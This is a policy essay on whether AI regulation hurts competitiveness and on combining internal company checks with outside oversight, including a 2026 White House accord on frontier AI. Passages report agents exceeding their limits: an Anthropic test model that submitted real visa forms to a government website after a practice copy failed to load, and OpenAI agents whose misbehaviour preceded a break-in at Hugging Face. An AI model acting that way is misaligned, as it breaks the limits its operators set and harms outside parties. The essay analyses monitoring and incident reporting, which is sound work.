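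Abiri also gives examples of regulators that helped companies move faster. Britain's financial regulator lets some companies test new products under its supervision in a "sandbox". These companies got authorisation 40% faster than usual and were 50% more likely to raise capital. But the regulator chooses which companies to admit and may choose the more promising ones.

American drug approval is a better example. The median review took 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to pay for reviews. From 2012 to 2022 the median was 9.9 months, and the agency was approving more drugs. This suggests that how long a review takes depends heavily on whether the regulator has enough staff and a deadline.

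Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

### What Europe's data protection law did to companies

The best evidence on how a technology law affects companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, requires companies to audit how they use that data, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, such as a Canadian online shop that ships to Europe (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*). So a foreign rival can avoid the law only by staying out of the European market.

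*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) studied 276,638 companies outside the EU between 2011 and 2020. It compared companies in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with companies in industries that sold little, before and after the EU's privacy law took effect. Profits at the more exposed technology companies fell by 2.1%, with no detectable change in sales. Their one-off expenses rose by more than a fifth and their wage bills by about a tenth, which suggests that profits fell because of compliance costs rather than lost customers. Across all the industries studied, the effect on profits was too small to distinguish from zero.

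The researchers could no longer detect the loss from 2019 onward, as we would expect if companies mainly paid to update their systems once. But they had only about half the usual amount of data for 2019 and almost none for 2020, so they could have missed a lasting effect. They also caution that something other than the law might explain the difference.

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) still cites a much larger estimate, from a study in which profits fell by 8% and sales by 2%. Those figures come from an earlier working paper on the same question, and the published version by Frey and Presidente does not support them.

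Researchers disagree more sharply about the law's effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. ITIF promoted the result in a 2022 commentary. The apps that remained became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

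Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google removed many of those apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would clear out old apps for the first time, and the store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. The law also applied to Apple's App Store, which had no comparable drop. Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had made a third of all apps unprofitable. This objection to the estimate of apps lost is convincing, but it is less decisive about new apps, because a developer who expected high compliance costs might never have started one.

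The evidence on investment is stronger. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that European technology start-ups lost funding relative to those in the United States and elsewhere, and that the youngest and most data-dependent companies lost the most. Johnson puts the fall in the number of deals at 26%. A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors in particular invested less in European start-ups.

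If investors moved some of their money from Europe to the United States, these comparisons would count it twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other, and so exaggerate how much investment the law destroyed. The shift would still make Europe less competitive, because competitiveness depends on how a region does relative to its rivals.

Larger companies seem to have gained relative to smaller ones. Websites responded to the law by using fewer outside technology suppliers, and they tended to keep the biggest. Johnson, who did some of this research, reports that this made the supplier market more concentrated. Within a few months, however, websites were using as many suppliers as before, partly because regulators did little to enforce the law against them. Stricter enforcement might have had larger effects, so these studies may understate what it costs to follow the law fully.

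For a leading AI developer, a 2.1% fall in profits would be small compared with revenue growth like Anthropic's, which was twelvefold in a year. The findings on start-ups are more worrying because, if AI laws deterred investors in the same way, the laws would mainly harm companies that might otherwise have challenged today's leaders.

### Small companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer parallel to the audits that Illinois will require. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* explains the act's two main duties. Every listed company must assess its own controls over financial reporting, and larger ones must also pay an independent auditor to examine those controls.

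Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth more than $1 billion. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* took these figures from a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The Act probably did not cause the whole gap, because an audit has fixed costs under any law and many small companies had until July 2007 to comply with the rules on internal controls.

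Almost two decades later, GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) similarly found that compliance cost large companies more money but burdened small ones more, and that exemptions had given small companies some relief. Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that Ann Wagner, who chairs a House subcommittee on capital markets, said in June 2025 that the independent audit could cost a small company more than $1 million a year. One million dollars is 2% of revenue for a company with $50 million in annual revenue, and about 0.0015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

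Some small companies avoided the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by leaving the stock market. A frontier developer cannot avoid the state AI laws this way because they apply to private companies too. But the revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois work much like the exemptions in Sarbanes-Oxley. They should spare start-ups most of the cost, although investors might still worry about what happens when a start-up crosses the threshold.

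### Can rules make a company more competitive?

In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to innovate, and that the innovations can offset some or all of the cost of complying. Economists now distinguish a weak version of this Porter hypothesis, in which rules cause companies to innovate, from a strong version, in which the innovations are worth more than the rules cost and so make the companies more competitive.

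Suppose a law requires a developer to monitor its AI agents, which costs $10 million. The developer invents a better monitoring tool and earns $4 million by selling it. The weak version is then true, but the developer is still $6 million worse off. The strong version would be true only if the developer earned more than $10 million from the tool.

A company might not do something profitable until a law requires it. Its managers may overlook the opportunity, as they can overlook risks, or customers may not trust its claims about safety until a law makes every company prove them. Both explanations are plausible for AI, but neither guarantees that the gains will exceed the costs.

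Abiri considers the evidence for the hypothesis strong. One of his examples is Tesla, which benefited from California's requirement that carmakers sell electric vehicles. The rule burdened most of Tesla's established competitors, so it might have made American carmaking more competitive while hurting most American carmakers. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) are more cautious in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, where they find some support for the weak version and describe the strong one as contested.

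Tomić and Dragičević used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to test whether three EU policies had reduced innovation. For each policy, they compared the growth of relevant patents in the EU and the United States.

| EU policy | Patents counted | Growth in the EU | Growth in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data security and encryption | 23% | 47% |
| GDPR | The same, international patents only | 71% | 44% |
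| Green Deal | Green technology | 20% | 3% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | 98% | 79% |

The number of European patents did not fall after any of the three. After GDPR, it grew more slowly than the number of American patents, but faster among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. The researchers treat having such multinational applicants or inventors as a sign of a patent's quality, though it may measure international cooperation instead.

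The row on the AI Act is the most relevant here but the least informative, because its "after" period is a single year, 2021, when the European Commission had only proposed the Act. The EU adopted it in 2024, so the comparison may show that the proposal did not drive companies away, but it cannot show the effect of the Act itself.

Patents are also a poor measure of a frontier developer's competitiveness. A lead in AI depends heavily on computing power, data and engineering skill, much of which companies keep secret rather than patent. More patents in data security might mean only that the law forced companies to invent ways of complying with it. That would support the weak Porter hypothesis but would not be evidence for or against the strong one.

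Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explain far more. However, they measure strictness with a general index of product-market regulation, which covers things like barriers to starting a business and does not isolate data or AI laws. Their estimate is good reason to doubt that regulation in general explains Europe's weakness in technology, but it doesn't show that every technology law is harmless.

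They also dispute the claim that regulation drives European talent to America. From 2018 to 2022, inventors living in the United States did more AI work for European patent applicants than inventors living in the EU did for American ones. But this comparison misses emigration, the most obvious kind of brain drain, because a researcher who moves from Paris to San Francisco is then counted as living in the United States.

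### Uncertain rules

Vinals Musquera and Brennen find mixed evidence on how regulation affects innovation, but more consistent evidence on the effects of uncertainty. When companies do not know what the rules will be or how regulators will enforce them, they tend to postpone investments they cannot easily reverse. For example, a company with the first medical device of its kind spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the companies that follow it. The difference shrinks when the regulator publishes objective guidance.

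Much of this evidence comes from outside technology, and some of it concerns uncertainty about interest rates, so it may not carry over fully to AI. The effects of a rule are also hard to separate from the effects of the uncertainty it creates, because nobody knows at first how a regulator will apply a new law.

The finding still suggests that trying to remove AI rules quickly could hold back innovation. In late 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that the order could have this effect because developers cannot tell which laws will survive. The White House's testing framework creates a similar problem, since developers cannot plan around a federal review if they cannot know how long it will last.

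Certainty can conflict with flexibility, though, as in the choice between California's fixed computing threshold and the EU's adjustable one.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Products released elsewhere but withheld from Europe are more direct evidence of delay. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but EU users had to wait until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy.

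Tomić and Dragičević cite two cases from 2024. In June, Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because the Digital Markets Act might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. European iPhone users got the features in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. In July, Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, after a dispute over whether it could train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. According to ITIF, Microsoft also delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how the Digital Markets Act would apply.

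Companies that want a law changed have a reason to blame it for delays, and Apple also needed time to add European languages. But companies lose sales when they withhold a product, which makes their complaints more credible.

These delays came from privacy and competition laws, and the companies did not blame a requirement to test for catastrophic risks. The delays also hurt European customers more than they slowed the companies' technical progress. A developer that withholds a model from Europe can release it in America on schedule and start work on the next one. It loses European revenue for a few months and may permanently lose some customers to a rival that complied sooner.

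### Paperwork is cheap and delay is expensive

Suppose a developer employs 200 people, at $500,000 each, to comply with every law on frontier AI. They would cost $100 million a year. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, $68 billion a year, that would be

$100 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.15% of revenue.

The same staff would cost a developer with revenue of $500 million 20% of that revenue, although it would presumably need fewer people. For the largest companies, even a compliance department several times this size would be a minor expense, but it could still do some harm if it took scarce safety researchers away from better work.

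Delay is a different matter because rivals keep improving in the meantime. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. During a delay of *d* days, the frontier's time horizon therefore grows by a factor of

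2^(*d*/110).

For a 30-day delay this is 2^(30/110) ≈ 1.21, an increase of 21%.

| Delay | Comparable case | Growth in the frontier's time horizon during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | A short round of safety tests | 1.09 times |
| 30 days | | 1.21 times |
| 110 days | The usual interval between major models | 2 times |
| 6 months | Baidu's wait to release ERNIE Bot | 3.2 times |
| 9.9 months | The median FDA review from 2012 to 2022 | 6.7 times |

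These figures assume the current pace continues, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into revenue. A customer who needs help with short emails may not care that a rival's model can now work alone for 33 hours rather than 27. But if a 30-day delay cost Anthropic even 5% of its revenue for those days, it would lose about $277 million, almost three times the annual cost of the compliance staff, and it could lose that much again if the next model were delayed.

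The harm also depends on what the developer may do while it waits. If it can use the new model in-house and keep working on the next one, it stays 30 days behind where it would have been. But if it cannot start the next model until the review ends, each cycle takes 140 days instead of 110. After a year, it would be about 78 days behind, and the frontier's time horizon would be 64% longer than its own.

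Among the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI draft would require tests before internal deployment, so a slow review could hold up the developer's own research. A review just before public release would cause less delay but would not address the risks of internal use. Evaluators who work inside the company during training could make testing before internal use less disruptive, because they would have finished much of their work by the time the model was ready.

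The competitiveness argument is weak against the law now in force in California and the one about to take effect in New York, because neither makes developers wait for permission. It is stronger against a law like the proposed MONITOR Act, which would make them wait. Giving the regulator a deadline and enough money to hire staff would help shorten the wait, as it seems to have done at the FDA.

Even a slow review would not put one American developer behind another if all of them had to wait. It would help only foreign developers that could sell without passing the same review. A law that covered every advanced model on the American market would remove that advantage there, but American developers could still lose customers in other countries. Holding back a model would also delay when foreign developers could start learning from it, which would offset a little of the loss.

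### Internal safety checks cause delay too

At the current pace, the frontier's time horizon grows by 21% during a developer's own 30-day safety test, just as it does during a 30-day government review. It would more than triple during six months of safety work like OpenAI's on GPT-4. This helps explain why developers have built faster, automated tests.

A day of delay from an internal check can hurt a company's competitiveness more than a day of delay from a law, because the company's rivals are almost never subject to that check. Someone who opposes outside rules because they slow American developers should therefore worry that competitive pressure will also shrink voluntary safety work, unless internal checks are much faster than outside rules.

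Internal testing can often be faster than external testing. A company's own testers can start during training, work on several checkpoints at once and extend a test only when they find something alarming. Managers can also cut a test short when a rival releases a better model, which reduces the company's competitive disadvantage but also reduces the protection for everyone else.

A check can also save time. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold more than five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose an accident like this delays a developer by 35 days, and better monitoring would add three days to each major model's schedule. The monitoring would save time on average if it had more than about a 9% chance (3 ÷ 35) of preventing such an accident during each model's development. OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have alerted it to the break-in, and its agents had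 already misbehaved in May and June. Three days of extra work would probably have been worthwhile even if its managers had cared only about keeping up with rivals.

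## Can internal and external checks strengthen each other?

Three extra days of monitoring would probably have been worth it for OpenAI, but the two employees who asked for better monitoring did not have the authority to require it. Hugging Face would surely have wanted the monitoring too, but nobody there knew that OpenAI's agents had already misbehaved in May and June.

The case for combining internal and external checks is that each supplies something the other lacks. Outsiders need evidence that only the company can produce, such as its logs and its models' raw chains of thought. The staff who produce this evidence cannot overrule executives, but a regulator or court can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes a version of this argument for California, and warns that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

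Internal and external checks could get far more flaws fixed together than either would alone, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a company's staff find and record 80% of its dangerous flaws, but managers under no outside pressure fix only 20% of those, or 16% of the total (0.8 × 0.2). A regulator working alone might find 10% of the flaws and get 90% of those fixed, or 9% of the total. If the regulator could act on everything the staff recorded, the company would fix 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

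But the staff may record fewer flaws once they know a regulator will read their records. If they recorded only 20% of the flaws, the company would fix 18%, hardly more than it would have fixed without the regulator.

### Company rules with the state behind them

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes safety rules to suit its own operations and a regulator approves them or sends them back. An internal compliance group, independent of the managers responsible for output, does most of the inspecting. If managers overrule the group, its head must tell the regulator. Government inspectors mainly check that the group is independent and competent, and the state can punish a company for breaking its own approved rules.

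If OpenAI had worked under such a system and its compliance head had backed the two employees, the executives could still have refused, but a regulator would have heard about the refusal months before the break-in. California's SB 53 is a looser law of this type, because it doesn't require an official to approve a developer's framework or anyone to report being overruled.

Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to have a range of penalties, which they draw as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, then moves up through warnings and fines to revoking the company's licence if it will not cooperate. Companies have good reason to cooperate early because the regulator can impose much harsher penalties later. American frontier developers do not hold such a licence, so regulators cannot threaten to revoke it.

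*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a related approach, in which rules require a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, instead of prescribing a technology or setting a required result. The paper recommends this approach where companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and officials cannot easily measure results. Food safety is one of its examples, since contamination can enter at many points in a factory and an inspector may not be able to see it. AI development seems to meet both conditions.

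Some evidence suggests that required planning works. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in 14 states that had adopted rules requiring plants to plan how to prevent pollution. Plants under these rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, although Massachusetts, for example, required companies only to make a plan, not to carry it out. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution, but the result is more encouraging than the record of Responsible Care, in which an industry association asked for similar planning without government backing.

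### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when a promise to self-regulate leads to action, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of these plants had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to police themselves.

Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties, or if they had often broken the rules before. Short and Toffel suggest that such threats can undermine managers' sense that they ought to obey the law. The plants chose whether to make the commitment, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of surveillance from other differences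 between them. Still, it suggests that routine inspection supports self-regulation and that promises from companies with bad records are less reliable. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### Does required paperwork replace judgment?

A company that has to document its safety work may start to treat writing the document as a substitute for that work. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and missed the danger that probably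 caused the fire. The defence ministry and an independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to catch these problems.

The internal and external checks on the Nimrod aircraft both relied on the same poor document. A second reviewer adds little if neither reviewer inspects the aircraft.

Defenders of management-based rules can reply that outsiders should test the controls directly. An inspector could ask a developer to demonstrate that its monitors catch an agent trying to reach the internet, and such a demonstration is much harder to fake than a plan for monitoring. This reply answers most of the objection for simple controls. It works less well for dangerous capabilities, because officials have no reliable test and may fall back on reading the company's argument.

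### Do lawsuits stop staff from writing things down?

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a conflict between learning from incidents and limiting legal liability for them. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. The same details that help others prevent the next incident also help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

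Companies respond to this risk after data breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that, to keep an investigation confidential, lawyers sometimes told investigators not to recommend improvements or limited which of the client's own staff could see the conclusions. Courts can order companies to hand over such findings, as a federal court did in 2020 when it made the bank Capital One give an outside firm's report on its 2019 breach to customers who were suing it.

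One reply is a safe harbour, a rule that spares people some penalties if they report promptly and meet certain conditions. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots and other staff can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. The EPA similarly drops the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own audits, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, though the company may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the law.

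AI developers have a further advantage because their agents produce transcripts automatically. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for incidents that nobody had written up. Staff who fear a lawsuit can avoid writing down why a control failed, but to hide what the model did they would have to delete records, which is riskier than writing nothing. A law could also require developers to keep the transcripts.

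A safe harbour gives the company a reason to report incidents, and whistleblower protection lets employees report those it won't. The two work best together, because managers are more likely to disclose an incident if they think an employee might do so first.

A safe harbour should probably protect a developer from regulatory fines for near-misses and minor incidents that it reports quickly. It should not stop victims from claiming compensation, or a developer could escape paying for serious harm by confessing to it. Developers would still have some reason to stay silent after the worst accidents, and I know of no design that removes that reason completely without being unfair to the victims.

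### Can companies capture the standards they help to write?

Regulators need companies' knowledge to write sensible standards, but companies can use their access to keep those standards weak. One case to examine is the White House accord, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). He began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

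Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation makes the companies' influence harder to dismiss, though it does not show that the money affected the accord.

Although Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the accord, not all of its terms are convenient for Meta. It calls for an outside auditor, and the Future of Life Institute had criticised Meta in July for lacking a way to audit its safety framework. The companies' influence is clearer in what the accord omits, such as penalties.

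Ayres and Braithwaite propose to counter capture through tripartism, in which public-interest groups see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and have the same right to take a company to court. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and a group that wants stricter rules. Companies could capture the group too, or object to showing it their secrets, so it would help if several groups could compete for the role. In AI, a regulator could vet a few such groups as it would vet an outside auditor.

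### What the White House accord commits six companies to do

The *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is an attempt to combine several of these checks without a law. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since taken xAI's place.

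webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
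3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to put these steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

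The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House wording quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

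In September, the internal team and the auditor were supposed to assess whether the controls worked, but their role in the December statement is to "monitor model safety". The change could matter because a team that monitors models is itself a control, so someone else still has to test whether it notices what it should.

The audit may also finish too late to inform the board's review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires its auditor on December 31 could hold its board review 31 days later, but Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI was due to take four months. The directors will therefore probably review whether the company has set up the four layers, with little evidence on whether the controls work.

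### What the Super Intelligence Force can demand

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, as its leaders. Clayton chairs it, and Ferguson is a vice chair alongside Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

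Five days later it had its first case. An Anthropic model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It made one visa application this way in May and 19 in August, none of which the department processed.

The task force responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear what penalties would follow or how the task force would enforce the demand. The statement cited no statute, and the accord's four layers do not include a duty to report incidents to the government, so it is doubtful that the task force can compel companies to report.

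*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, less than two weeks after the accord's last date. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

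On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what to report. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, so it should cover the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 may not. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become control incidents.

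The visa applications show how much a reporting duty depends on internal checks. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on October 8, so immediate reporting would have saved perhaps two weeks. The rest of the delay, about four months, came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, and only better internal monitoring could have shortened it.

The task force offers companies little reason to be candid. In its statement, it tells them to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement but promises nothing in return for a prompt report. Ferguson's agency is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, so either company might be giving evidence to the agency investigating it. Anthropic came forward anyway, but a less open company could reasonably decide that it was safer not to look as hard for problems.

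### Who sees the evidence, and who can force a change?

| Commitment | Date | Who sees the evidence | Who can force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Formed by December 31 | Managers and the board committee | Managers and the board |
| External auditor | Hired by December 31 | The board committee; others only if the company agrees | The board |
| Process for putting controls in place | Announced by December 31 | The public | Managers and the board |
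| Minimum standards for controls | In place by January 31 | The company; publication is optional | Managers and the board |
| Review by a board committee | Aim of January 31 | The directors | The board |

The last column lists nobody outside the company. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other", but the accord does not let one company see another's audit. In the repeated game between two developers, each could deter the other from cutting corners only if it could tell when the other had done so.

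The accord may still change what happens inside a company. An auditor who reports to directors can bypass executives who would rather not hear bad news, and the two OpenAI employees could also have taken their warning to the committee's auditors if they had been able to reach them. The effect depends on the board. OpenAI already has a committee that may be able to stop a release, but it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could do so independently of the executives.

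The accord prescribes no consequence for a company that misses a date. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) makes the same point about the original text. The White House could criticise the company or give its contracts to a rival. The FTC might also bring a deception case against a company that told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none. Such a case would be much harder to bring against a company that hired its auditor a month late, or whose board aimed to meet in January and met in March.

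Short and Toffel's findings favour the accord in one respect, because the companies signed it without an explicit threat of penalties. But no inspector visits the companies, and several have broken earlier promises. OpenAI, for example, never gave its safety team the computing power it had pledged.

### What would make the accord constrain a company

The accord first needs terms that a company could clearly break. It allows an "auditor or evaluator", so OpenAI could argue that it met the commitment in November with Transluce's six-week pilot, even though Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. A date for finishing the audit, a minimum scope and a definition of independence would rule out the weakest forms of compliance.

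Someone outside the company would then have to read the result. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a redacted copy of each audit to go to state officials, and the accord could include the same requirement now. The task force would need staff who could understand the reports and recheck some of the findings. Employees would need a protected way to contact the task force, and companies would need a safe harbour for near-misses they reported promptly. Keeping the near-miss reports from the FTC's investigators would be sensible.

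The hardest thing to add is power over a company that refuses to fix a problem. Congress could give an agency that power. The administration could act sooner by writing the accord's terms into federal contracts, so that a company that broke them would lose business or have to pay. Contract terms would not constrain a developer that cared little about government sales. Officials could also excuse a company they liked, a particular risk when executives are political donors.

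### Developers outside the accord

Stan reports in the article on Zuckerberg's draft that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Foreign developers are also outside it. Their absence should hardly affect competition for now, because little in the accord is expensive. If a full audit took ten people a year, at $500,000 each, it would cost $5 million, or less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

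Leaving companies out of the accord would matter much more if it became strict. If the signatories had to hold each new model for 30 days while an auditor finished, the frontier's time horizon would grow by about 21% during the wait, and Microsoft or Amazon could release a model. The signatories would then have good reason to press for weaker standards, and they could do so because they write the standards themselves. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will also communicate with them through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

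A company outside the accord is not necessarily less careful. In Stelling and colleagues' 2025 comparison of safety frameworks, Microsoft, which has not signed, scored higher on internal audit than any signatory, and Nvidia, a signatory, scored zero. But customers may assume that the six signatories are the safe choice, which could give them a commercial advantage before anyone has tested their controls. Responsible Care similarly reassured investors about chemical companies that were no cleaner than their rivals.

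The six could not easily solve this by agreeing to delay releases, because rivals that coordinate release dates risk breaking antitrust law. A statute could require the same delay of every developer that sells advanced models in the United States, including Microsoft, Amazon and foreign companies. The signatories would then lose less under a demanding standard and have more reason to want their competitors inspected.
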